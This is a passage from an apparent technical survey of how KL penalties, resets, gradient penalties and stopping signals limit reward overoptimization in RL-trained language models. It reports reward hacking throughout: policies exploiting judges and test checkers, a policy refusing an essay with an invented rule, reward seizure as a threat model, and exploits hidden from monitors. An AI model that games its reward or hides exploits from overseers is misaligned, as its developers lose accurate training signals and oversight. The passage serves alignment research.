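A reference that is properly uncertain in new situations has the opposite weakness, which Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Designers can't use the people whose conduct they trust as a reference policy, so they use a model that predicts what those people would do. An agent can stay close to that model and still act differently from the people.

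Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, but the model gives it a probability of 1% because of uncertainty about what the person would do. The divergence of the person from the model is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the model predicts the person very well. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it. Yet the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

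Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event, and from then on predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. Because data from before the event fit both equally well, the twin loses weight only for its extra length, by a factor of 2 for each additional bit.

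An agent can exploit this by waiting for the event and then acting as the twin predicts. If describing the twin takes 20 extra bits, the predictor gives it about a millionth of the original's weight, and switching adds about 14 nats to the agent's penalty. The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it goes on acting. The penalty does not depend on how trustworthy the person was. It is small if the event and the reward function are simple to describe, and "add up the rewards" is very simple.

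More training data helps little, because new situations keep arising. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after a great deal of driving.

The theorem shows that such policies exist within a modest KL limit, but it does not show that training will find one. Such a policy is also dangerous only if near-maximal reward is bad, for instance because seizing control of the reward is the surest way to get it. And no real system can run the idealised predictor. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on a language model.

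#### The silent teacher

The researchers used Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained the teacher's side with reinforcement learning, where the reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply was. An ordinary per-token penalty proved hard to tune, so they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation.

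The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, so a long series of empty turns adds up to many moderate rewards. The agent used most of its divergence budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the untrained model also predicted more empty turns, so continuing added almost nothing to the penalty. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns.

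GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat teacher in 85% of cases and over the 20-nat teacher in 89%. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of roughly one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student's remarks in even that many real conversations. The agent had therefore probably moved further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

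Cohen and colleagues conclude that engineers should watch the total divergence from the reference policy rather than the average per token. A total budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.08 nats per token, and the same budget averages even less in longer conversations. Yet empty replies were about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones with a budget of 10 nats, and more common with 20.

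The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitative model into a simple pattern that suits the reward while incurring only a small penalty. It does not confirm that the most rewarding policies are generally simple, and the resulting behavior was rude rather than catastrophic. The reference model also had no safety training. A model that designers have tested and found well behaved is a better anchor, but their tests can't cover unprecedented situations.

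#### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a replacement. The imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three hypotheses give an action 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

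If the set contains the true description of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Requests for help become rarer over time.

The guarantee has drawbacks, though. An agent held this close to human conduct might not reach its full ability, and if the hypotheses disagree enough, it may be unable to act at all. Nobody yet has a practical way to build the imitator, either. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic. They don't blame the choice of KL for these problems. A limit on total variation distance, which adds up plain differences in probability, would behave worse even with a perfect copy of the trusted person,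 because the only actions it makes more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward.

### Rare responses with extreme rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found another gap in the guarantee, which depends on the size of the largest reward errors. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

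The proof uses policies that raise the probability of a reward above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, as t grows. Suppose that under the reference policy the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and that c = 1. At t = 100, the probability rises from one in a million to 1%, which adds about 1.5 to the average reward and gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.08 nats. At t = 10,000, the same gain requires a divergence of only 0.002 nats. With an exponential tail, the divergence would stay close to one nat, because extreme rewards become rare too quickly for it to shrink. Heavy tails also make Z infinite at every b, so the formula for the optimum no longer applies.

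If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy of this kind can have an unlimited proxy reward while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, lowering b makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without bound.

It matters a great deal whether the proxy's errors are independent of true quality. Suppose the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores may still go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues show that in such cases, selecting for ever higher proxy reward can bring the expected true reward back to its starting level.

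Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed by using two open ones to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best text from this search in 1% of its outputs would have diverged from the reference policy by 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The results also suggest that heavy tails may not explain the known cases of overoptimization, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on the true reward.

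#### Later answers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence,

D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)]^α, with α > 1,

which approaches KL as α approaches 1. A higher α gives more weight to outcomes whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the example with tail 1/t³, the order-2 divergence is 4.6 nats at t = 100 and 9.2 nats at t = 10,000, so the rarer exploit costs more and not less. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the reward can inflate for a broad family of heavy tails. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher orders kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did.

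Another approach is to fix the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model fine-tuned to avoid overestimating responses. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic model did better without it.

Designers can also cap the reward, which rules out heavy tails. A program that checks answers and gives only 0 or 1 caps it automatically. Lambert reports that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models, which train agents to use tools, have no KL penalty, and argues that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization.

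A capped reward can still be wrong. Suppose the reference policy passes a set of software tests honestly in 10% of attempts and by an exploit in 1%. The formula multiplies both probabilities by exp(1/b), so their ratio stays at ten to one. At b = 0.1, the optimal policy passes nearly every time, and about 9% of its answers are exploits.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit. If a checker accepts some wrong answers, the complete training record would be the same if the right answers it accepted were wrong and the wrong ones were right. Any update that reduces exploits in one case would reduce correct answers in the other. A penalty based only on the policy and the checker therefore can't guarantee fewer exploits without also reducing correct answers. That guarantee requires more information about correctness. In their experiments, auditing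 some of the accepted answers reduced exploits and increased correctness.

### Distance in the situations an agent visits

The silent teacher and the heavy-tailed policies both show that small, well-aimed changes can add very little KL divergence. If a programming agent starts to insert a security flaw in one task out of 1,000, where its reference would do so in one out of a million, the divergence is about 0.006 nats. By comparison, a harmless change of writing style that adds 0.05 nats per token comes to 15 nats over a 300-token answer.

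In tasks with many steps, slight changes to each action can also add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller for people with diabetes. Its proxy reward overemphasized the cost of insulin, so the trained controller tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy did. Its actions stayed close to the reference, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

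They propose comparing occupancy measures instead, which are the distributions of the situations each policy reaches and the actions it takes there. In the insulin example, these distributions include glucose levels, so harmful changes in glucose increase the measured distance from the reference policy. They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, the average of P/Q − 1 over outcomes drawn from P, where P is the policy's distribution and Q is the reference's. This grows much faster than KL when a policy does things its reference almost never did.

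Their theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ > 0 in the situations the reference policy visits. Measuring each reward's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

The bound applies to the three-response example because, with a single response per prompt, the occupancy measure is the distribution of responses. The correlation in this example is 0.61. At b = 2, χ² is 0.50, and the bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.034. It actually rises by 0.037. At b = 1, χ² is 15.7, and the bound allows a fall of up to 0.19. The actual fall is 0.18. In practice, designers have to estimate the correlation.

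Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in four simulated environments with many steps. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better, with traffic and glucose in thousands. In the tomato environment, a robot can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
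|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The ordinary penalty prevented disaster in every environment, but it essentially did not improve on the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose environments. The occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible improvement in glucose control but little in the pandemic simulation. These results use the best coefficient for each method, chosen using the true reward, which designers outside a laboratory would not have.

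Occupancy is also harder to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to distinguish the situations the two policies reach, and that network's errors carry over into the anchor. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two distances are the same, and only the choice of divergence matters. In that setting, χ² scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. The case for occupancy is stronger for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on occupancy measures would still be vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors.

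### Distance in a reward model's latent space

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that a penalty on token probabilities restricts harmless changes too much, so they measure distance inside the reward model instead. Their reward model compresses each response into a short list of numbers, called its latent representation. They train it with the information bottleneck method, which rewards the compression for keeping what predicts human preferences and penalises it for keeping anything else.

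The responses of the model before reinforcement learning form a cloud in this space, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The penalty on a new response with representation s is proportional to its Mahalanobis distance,

√[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)],

which measures distance from the centre in standard deviations. A shift of 0.5 is small in a direction where the cloud has a standard deviation of 1, but it counts as 5 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1. A response can be worded quite differently from anything in the cloud and incur little penalty, as long as its representation is ordinary.

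Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward were clear outliers in this space. Miao and colleagues also compared the new penalty with a KL penalty, using the same reward model for both and GPT-4 as judge. With Llama2-7B, the new penalty won 57% of comparisons and lost 13% on helpfulness prompts, and won 30% and lost 24% on harmlessness prompts. Results for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were similar. Most of the advantage was in helpfulness, which fits the claim that the KL penalty had restricted useful changes.

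The outliers did not appear in the latent space of an ordinary reward model, so the method depends on this particular kind of compression. An exploit that differs from normal responses only in features the compression has discarded would not appear as an outlier and would incur no extra penalty. GPT-4 both labelled the exploits and judged the results, so any systematic errors in its judgement would affect both findings.

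### Why an entropy bonus is not an anchor

Many reinforcement learning algorithms reward a policy for being unpredictable. They add a multiple of its entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) · ln π(y), which is highest when every response is equally likely. This resembles a KL penalty because both discourage the policy from settling on a single response. In fact, as *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes, an entropy bonus is a reverse KL penalty whose reference is the uniform distribution. With N possible responses,

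KL(π ‖ uniform) = ln N − H(π).

For a language model, a uniform distribution produces random text, which carries no information about the intended goal. In the three-response example, a uniform reference policy gives the exploit a starting probability of one third instead of 1%. At b = 2, that probability rises to 82%, compared with 8% under the original reference policy.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using a learned reward model. At a learning rate where the KL penalty gave stable training, every model with an entropy bonus quickly overoptimized, whatever the size of the bonus. A learning rate ten times lower stabilised the smallest and largest models. However, the smallest did about as well with no bonus, so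 the bonus had not stabilised it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized with all six sizes of bonus, even at a learning rate 20 times lower.

They argue that the entropy bonus, unlike the KL penalty, doesn't pull a policy back toward its reference. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away, but the entropy bonus grows whenever the policy produces text to which it assigns low probability, so the bonus can reward further movement. Limiting the size of each update didn't stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from drifting, even when the limits were extremely tight.

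Each setting had only one run, on one task, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst may be due to chance. Çağatan and Akgün also tried reversing the sign of the bonus so that it rewarded predictability. This prevented overoptimization in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, but no setting they tried gave a stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

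## Setting the strength of the anchor and deciding when to stop

Designers who use a KL penalty have to choose its coefficient b, a reference policy, and when to end the run. These choices overlap, because a higher b and a shorter run both leave the policy closer to where it started. Much of the work on them builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), designed to measure how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its reference.

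### The overoptimization curve

Plotting true reward over a whole run takes many human ratings. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting them by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They defined its scores as the true reward, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy, with no KL penalty, and recorded both the proxy score and the true reward.

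The true reward rose and then fell. Its gain over the starting policy closely followed

R = d · (A − B · ln d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

A and B are constants fitted to each set-up. A sets how quickly the true reward grows at first, and B how quickly the growth fades. The peak is where the slope is zero:

A − B · ln d − B = 0, so ln d = A/B − 1.

With A = 1 and B = 0.4, the true reward peaks at ln d = 1.5, where d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20 nats. The reward falls back to its starting level at ln d = A/B = 2.5, where the divergence is about 148 nats.

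According to this formula, the curve is fairly flat around its peak. A policy gets 95% of the possible gain if training stops at half the optimal KL divergence, 92% at twice the optimum, and 61% at four times the optimum. These percentages are the same for any A and B. In the experiments without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. A run whose true reward peaks after 1,000 updates would therefore lose the whole gain by about update 2,700.

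A KL budget that suits one method may not suit another. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its divergence from the starting policy is only ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 10 nats for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL for the same gain in reward. The curve also averages over prompts, so a rare but serious fault could become more common well before the peak.

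### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues then trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. In their experiments, true reward depended only on the KL divergence, whatever the penalty coefficient, whereas a useful penalty would have given more true reward at the same divergence. Policies trained with a penalty followed the same curve but stopped sooner, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. They did earn more proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and true reward.

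If this held generally, choosing b would be equivalent to choosing when to stop. A penalty would still have a practical advantage, since the policy would settle even if nobody ended the run in time. But Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. Their algorithm, PPO, already limited how far each update could move the policy, and this limit seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did. They did not know why.

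Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the same pattern with newer models. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the source of true reward and trained a smaller judge to imitate its scores. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against this judge with b set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies exploited the judge in similar ways.

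Another of their results casts doubt on the synthetic true reward itself. When the smaller judge reasoned in writing before giving a score, the policies trained with it also scored very well with gpt-oss-120b, but they did so through elaborate tricks. Asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, one policy refused, invented a usage rule against writing essays, and added a note saying the refusal was correct. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, also preferred such answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing test. A true reward that never declines may therefore mean that the policy has learned to fool both scorers.

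#### Aiming for a divergence instead of a coefficient

Because b is measured in units of reward, a good value for one reward model may be far too high or low for another. Lambert describes how the first project to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models avoided this problem. Its engineers chose a target KL divergence and let a controller adjust b after every step:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

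new b = old b · (1 + 0.1e).

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 12, the relative error e is 0.2 and the penalty coefficient b rises by 2%. At that rate, b doubles in 35 steps. Because b adjusts to keep the policy near the target, runs with different random seeds end up at about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare. If the true reward depends only on KL, as Gao and colleagues found, setting a KL target is also more direct than setting b. Even so, engineers have mostly returned to a small fixed b or to no penalty at all.

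### Resetting the policy or its reference

An anchor can also work by moving the policy back at intervals. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) keep a running average of the policy's weights during training. At each reset, they replace the policy with this average and restart the average from the original model. Resetting the policy directly to the original model would lose more of what it had learned, and an average that never restarted would itself drift. Elastic Reset did better than either of these simpler resets in a test on film reviews.

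They also trained a model to translate French into German by way of English, rewarding only the German. The English could therefore deteriorate as long as the German was correct. With a KL penalty, the German scored 33.2 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and the English scored 30.8. With Elastic Reset, the German scored 32.9 and the English 36.3, which was as good as before reinforcement learning. In a larger test, they trained LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions. The share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 11.0% to 7.8% with a KL penalty alone, but stayed at 11.0% when they added Elastic Reset.

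The rewards in this study are weaker evidence because Noukhovitch and colleagues had no separate true reward. They scored the LLaMA policies with the training reward model and two others trained on the same kind of data. Gao and colleagues' penalised policies had also earned more proxy reward per nat of KL divergence but no more true reward. The preserved English and programming skills are better evidence, although they concern abilities rather than goals. The method also needs a schedule for the resets, which the researchers set by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting.

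Reference resets periodically replace the reference with the current policy and leave the policy unchanged. In theory, this only weakens the anchor. If training reached the optimum before each reset, every stage would multiply the probability of a response by exp(r/b), so i stages would give the same result as a single stage with coefficient b/i. In the earlier example of an exploit that starts at 1%, four stages at b = 2 would raise it to 98%, as a single stage at b = 0.5 does.

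Real training doesn't follow this theory closely. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarise online posts and used a larger reward model as the true reward. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries in 62.2% of comparisons when the reference model was fixed and 78.1% with resets. No value of b matched this with a fixed reference model. Resets also clearly helped two of the other three models and made almost no difference to the third.

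However, summarisation doesn't test the main risk of a moving reference. If the policy is already using an exploit when the reference is reset, the new reference includes the exploit, and the penalty no longer pulls the policy back to its original behaviour. Elastic Reset has less of this risk because its average always restarts from the original model.

### Penalising steep rewards

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work because they steer training toward flat regions of the reward. Many exploits depend on narrow quirks of the scorer, such as a judge that gives high marks to a wrong answer in one format. A slightly different answer scores much lower, so the reward has a sharp peak at the exploit. In their summarisation runs, the gradient was large just after each reset and shrank later in the stage, along with the reward model's errors on the policy's answers.

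They therefore tried penalising the size of the gradient directly, by maximising

J(π) − γ · ‖∇J(π)‖²,

where J is now the expected proxy reward alone and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the exact top of any peak, sharp or flat, so the penalty matters only because training never sits exactly at the top. Suppose that the policy is again one number and that the reward near a peak is h − (c/2)x², where x is the distance from the top and c the sharpness. If noise keeps the policy about 0.1 from the top and γ is 0.01, a flat peak with c = 1 loses about 0.005 in reward and penalty combined. A sharp peak with c = 100 loses 0.5 in reward and another 1 in penalty. It would have to be about 1.5 higher than the flat peak to be worth climbing.

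Ackermann and colleagues estimate the extra term by computing the gradient a second time after a small change to the weights. In their mathematics runs, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a negligible increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. The chat column gives the win rate against reference answers, as judged by the model that supplied the preference data. The mathematics columns give true accuracy on school problems after training with two scorers.

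| Training | Chat, learned reward model | Mathematics, program checks answers | Mathematics, small model judges answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 21.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 27.1% | – | – |
| Gradient penalty | 29.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty made little difference when a program checked the answers. For a smaller model, which the researchers trained three times, it lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. With a judge that the policy could fool, it prevented a collapse. The last column is consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings, since a penalty that only stopped the policy in time would also produce a good result at the end of a run. The chat result is harder to reconcile with those findings, because Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping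 for every method in that column and the KL penalty still helped.

Gradient regularization was the best method in all three columns, but the theory behind it assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually, whereas in mathematics one wrong digit can make an answer worthless. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty could favour an exploit if the reward around it is flat. The limit on checker-based penalties from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* also applies, because the gradient of the proxy reward contains no independent information about which answers are correct.

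### Why many recipes dropped the penalty

Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often removed the KL penalty so that the models would learn more. A model that starts out solving few problems has to change a lot, and the penalty discourages large changes. Overoptimization also seemed less of a danger with checkable rewards. Many of these recipes also use each problem only once, and the supply of new problems keeps the model exploring.

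These reasons don't hold for every task. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training to reason about space in videos easily collapsed without a penalty, and that b = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. Programs that check answers can also be unreliable. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. They had a language model review the tasks, and it flagged 76.4% for tests too weak to ensure a correct solution and 10.9% for giving away the answer in the starting files. Training on repaired tasks raised the agent's score on a separate benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%. Better checks may therefore partly replace an anchor.

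*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a penalty is needed again for long tasks that use tools, because realistic environments with automatic tests are scarce and training has to reuse the same tasks many times. The paper's recipe, CANOPY, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on only 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. The model attempted every task 32 times at each of 90 training steps.

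With this kind of training, a task is informative only if some attempts succeed and others fail, because otherwise every advantage is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed result in n attempts is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a hard task with a success rate of p = 0.05, the chance that the attempts include both a success and a failure is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Once p reaches 0.99, the chance is only 28% even with 32 attempts. So the model has little left to learn from late in training, and even less if its behaviour has also stopped varying.

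Pu and colleagues trained one copy with b = 0.0001 and one without a penalty. The two did about equally well until around step 70. Then the entropy of the copy without a penalty collapsed to 0.038, compared with 0.217 for the anchored copy, and its success rate on development tasks stalled at 81.6%. The anchored copy reached 87.3%. Removing the penalty lowered the result on the main test by 7 percentage points, though they ran each variant only once. For a second project on software repair, they set b a hundred times higher, at 0.01, so the right strength depended on the task even within one research group.

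The penalty in this experiment kept the model's behaviour varied, which preserved its ability to keep learning. Pu and colleagues use "policy drift" for several training problems, including biased averaging over long and short attempts. Only one of these problems, a substitute reward that pulls the policy away from success at the task, resembles goal drift. The researchers did not test whether the anchor preserved honesty or any other aligned behaviour.

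### Drift from the sampling policy

Pu and colleagues found that a different kind of drift did more damage, in which the policy being updated moves away from the sampling policy, the one that generated the attempts. This happens when engineers split a batch of attempts into several updates, because the first update already changes the policy. When Pu and colleagues split each batch into two updates, performance fell by 17.4 points.

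Long tasks make such mismatches more common. The policy may change several times during a single attempt, and the software that generates text may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Ivison and colleagues found that their runs often collapsed after 300 steps. They used an algorithm that ignores any token whose probability differs too much between generation and training, raised the numerical precision of the model's output layer, and increased the number of attempts per task. The reliability of the test environments could also determine whether a run collapsed at step 300 or continued smoothly to step 1,000.

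Lambert, a researcher on that project, says a small KL penalty toward the original model made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe leaves it out. He sees this as part of a wider trend in which regularization is returning for agents that use tools, but with the sampling policy as the reference instead of the original model.

This kind of regularization keeps training stable but, like PPO's limit on each update, doesn't hold a policy near its original goal. KL grows roughly with the square of the distance a policy moves, so 100 updates of 0.001 nats each in the same direction leave it about 10 nats from where it started. Recipes that use only this kind of limit therefore rely on the reward or other training data to keep the behaviour aligned.

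### Knowing when to stop without a true reward

Outside an experiment, designers can't plot the true reward to see where it peaks, so they need some other sign that the policy has started to exploit the scorer.

Two of the methods already described provide a signal for when to stop training. In Ackermann and colleagues' run with a model as judge, the gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the judge, so a sudden rise could serve as a warning. Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B with an ordinary reward model and used a special reward model, in which exploits show up as outliers, to decide when to stop. GPT-4 rated the resulting policy above one trained to the end with the same ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. Both signals can miss exploits. The gradient may stay small when an exploit lies on a flat part of the reward, and some exploits may not stand out from normal answers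 in the special reward model.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) developed a signal that needs only the policy itself. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. A cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the answers against the rubrics, and three much stronger models also checked them for comparison.

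The weaker checker was easy to exploit. During the medical run, the share of its newly satisfied criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%, despite a KL penalty with b = 0.01. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

Their signal, the self-internalization gap, compares how the policy answers with and without the rubric in front of it. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers per question with the rubric C in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric:

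gap = average of [ln π(y | x) − ln π(y | x, C)] per token.

If the average log-probability of a token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. If the policy instead learns to exploit flaws in the checker, training no longer pushes it toward the way it behaves with the rubric, so the gap stops closing or widens again.

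In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' reward. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was not useful as a warning. Mahmoud and colleagues also measured the loss from stopping at the wrong time in three medical runs with the cheap checker. Compared with the best checkpoint, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the stronger models' reward, while stopping at the training reward's peak lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The gap located the best stopping point very accurately, but in these runs even a poor stopping point lost little of the stronger models' reward. Each configuration had only one training run.

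The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric. The rubrics put most of their weight on rewarding answers for including things, and very little on penalising errors or padding. Even in a medical run with a much better checker, the three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. Based on the judgments without the rubric, the best time to stop may have been much earlier, or before training began.

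Forecasting reward exploitation before a training run could help designers plan the run. *SimHack* (2026) describes a method for predicting the step at which at least half of a policy's attempts will exploit the reward. The method's developers used the predictions to choose safer training schedules and find prompts that contributed unusually strongly to exploitation. In the training that followed, exploitation began later and the models did better at the real task. A threshold of one half is late for a dangerous exploit, though, and the method predicts only exploitation that a monitor can detect.

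Adding such a monitor to the reward to discourage exploits can teach the policy to hide them from the monitor, according to work by Baker and colleagues cited in *SimHack*. Using the monitor only to decide when to stop puts much less pressure on the policy to hide exploits, because no update rewards an attempt for escaping detection.

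## Mixing alignment data and second rewards into training

Engineers can mix training signals by adding a monitor's score to the reward, adding an auxiliary loss on other data, or interleaving alignment prompts with the task prompts. These methods change the direction in which training moves the policy, whereas a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in any direction.

### Three objectives

OpenAI used an auxiliary loss for InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning had made the model better at following instructions but worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the team countered this by continuing some of the original pretraining at the same time. Training maximised

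J(π) = E[r(x, y) − b · ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))] + c · E[ln π(z)],

where z is a passage from the pretraining data of GPT-3, the model that InstructGPT started from. The last term is high when the policy still predicts ordinary text well. The team used eight passages for every reinforcement learning episode, with b = 0.02 and c = 27.8, and added the two gradients together before each update.

"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" adds an auxiliary loss on pretraining text to reinforcement learning. This reduced the performance drops on every test, though the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. Raising the coefficient of the KL penalty instead lowered the reward more and never fully restored the reading scores. The auxiliary loss was used here to preserve skills, but it could equally be applied to transcripts of good conduct.

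With interleaving, a share q of the prompts in each batch comes from alignment data:

J(π) = (1 − q) · E_task[r_task(x, y)] + q · E_align[r_align(x, y)].

The policy generates its own answers to both kinds of prompt, and each kind has its own scorer. If the alignment data comes with answers to imitate, ln π(y | x) replaces r_align, and interleaving becomes an auxiliary loss whose weight depends on the share. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) cites AgentAlign, by Zhang and colleagues, as an example. AgentAlign combines refusals of harmful requests with examples of an agent carrying out harmless ones in several steps, to teach the agent to tell the two kinds of request apart.

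A combined reward scores each task response twice:

J(π) = E[r_task(x, y) + w · r_align(x, y)].

A combined reward can penalise an exploit in the response where it occurs, whereas interleaved prompts reduce exploits in the task only if good behaviour carries over from one kind of prompt to the other. But a combined reward needs a scorer that can recognise bad conduct in the middle of a task.

### How mixing differs from anchoring

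*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models that keep learning new tasks, makes a similar distinction between replaying old data and penalising changes to important weights. Replay protects more directly against forgetting, but engineers have to store the old data, which can raise privacy problems. A penalty needs little storage and no old data.

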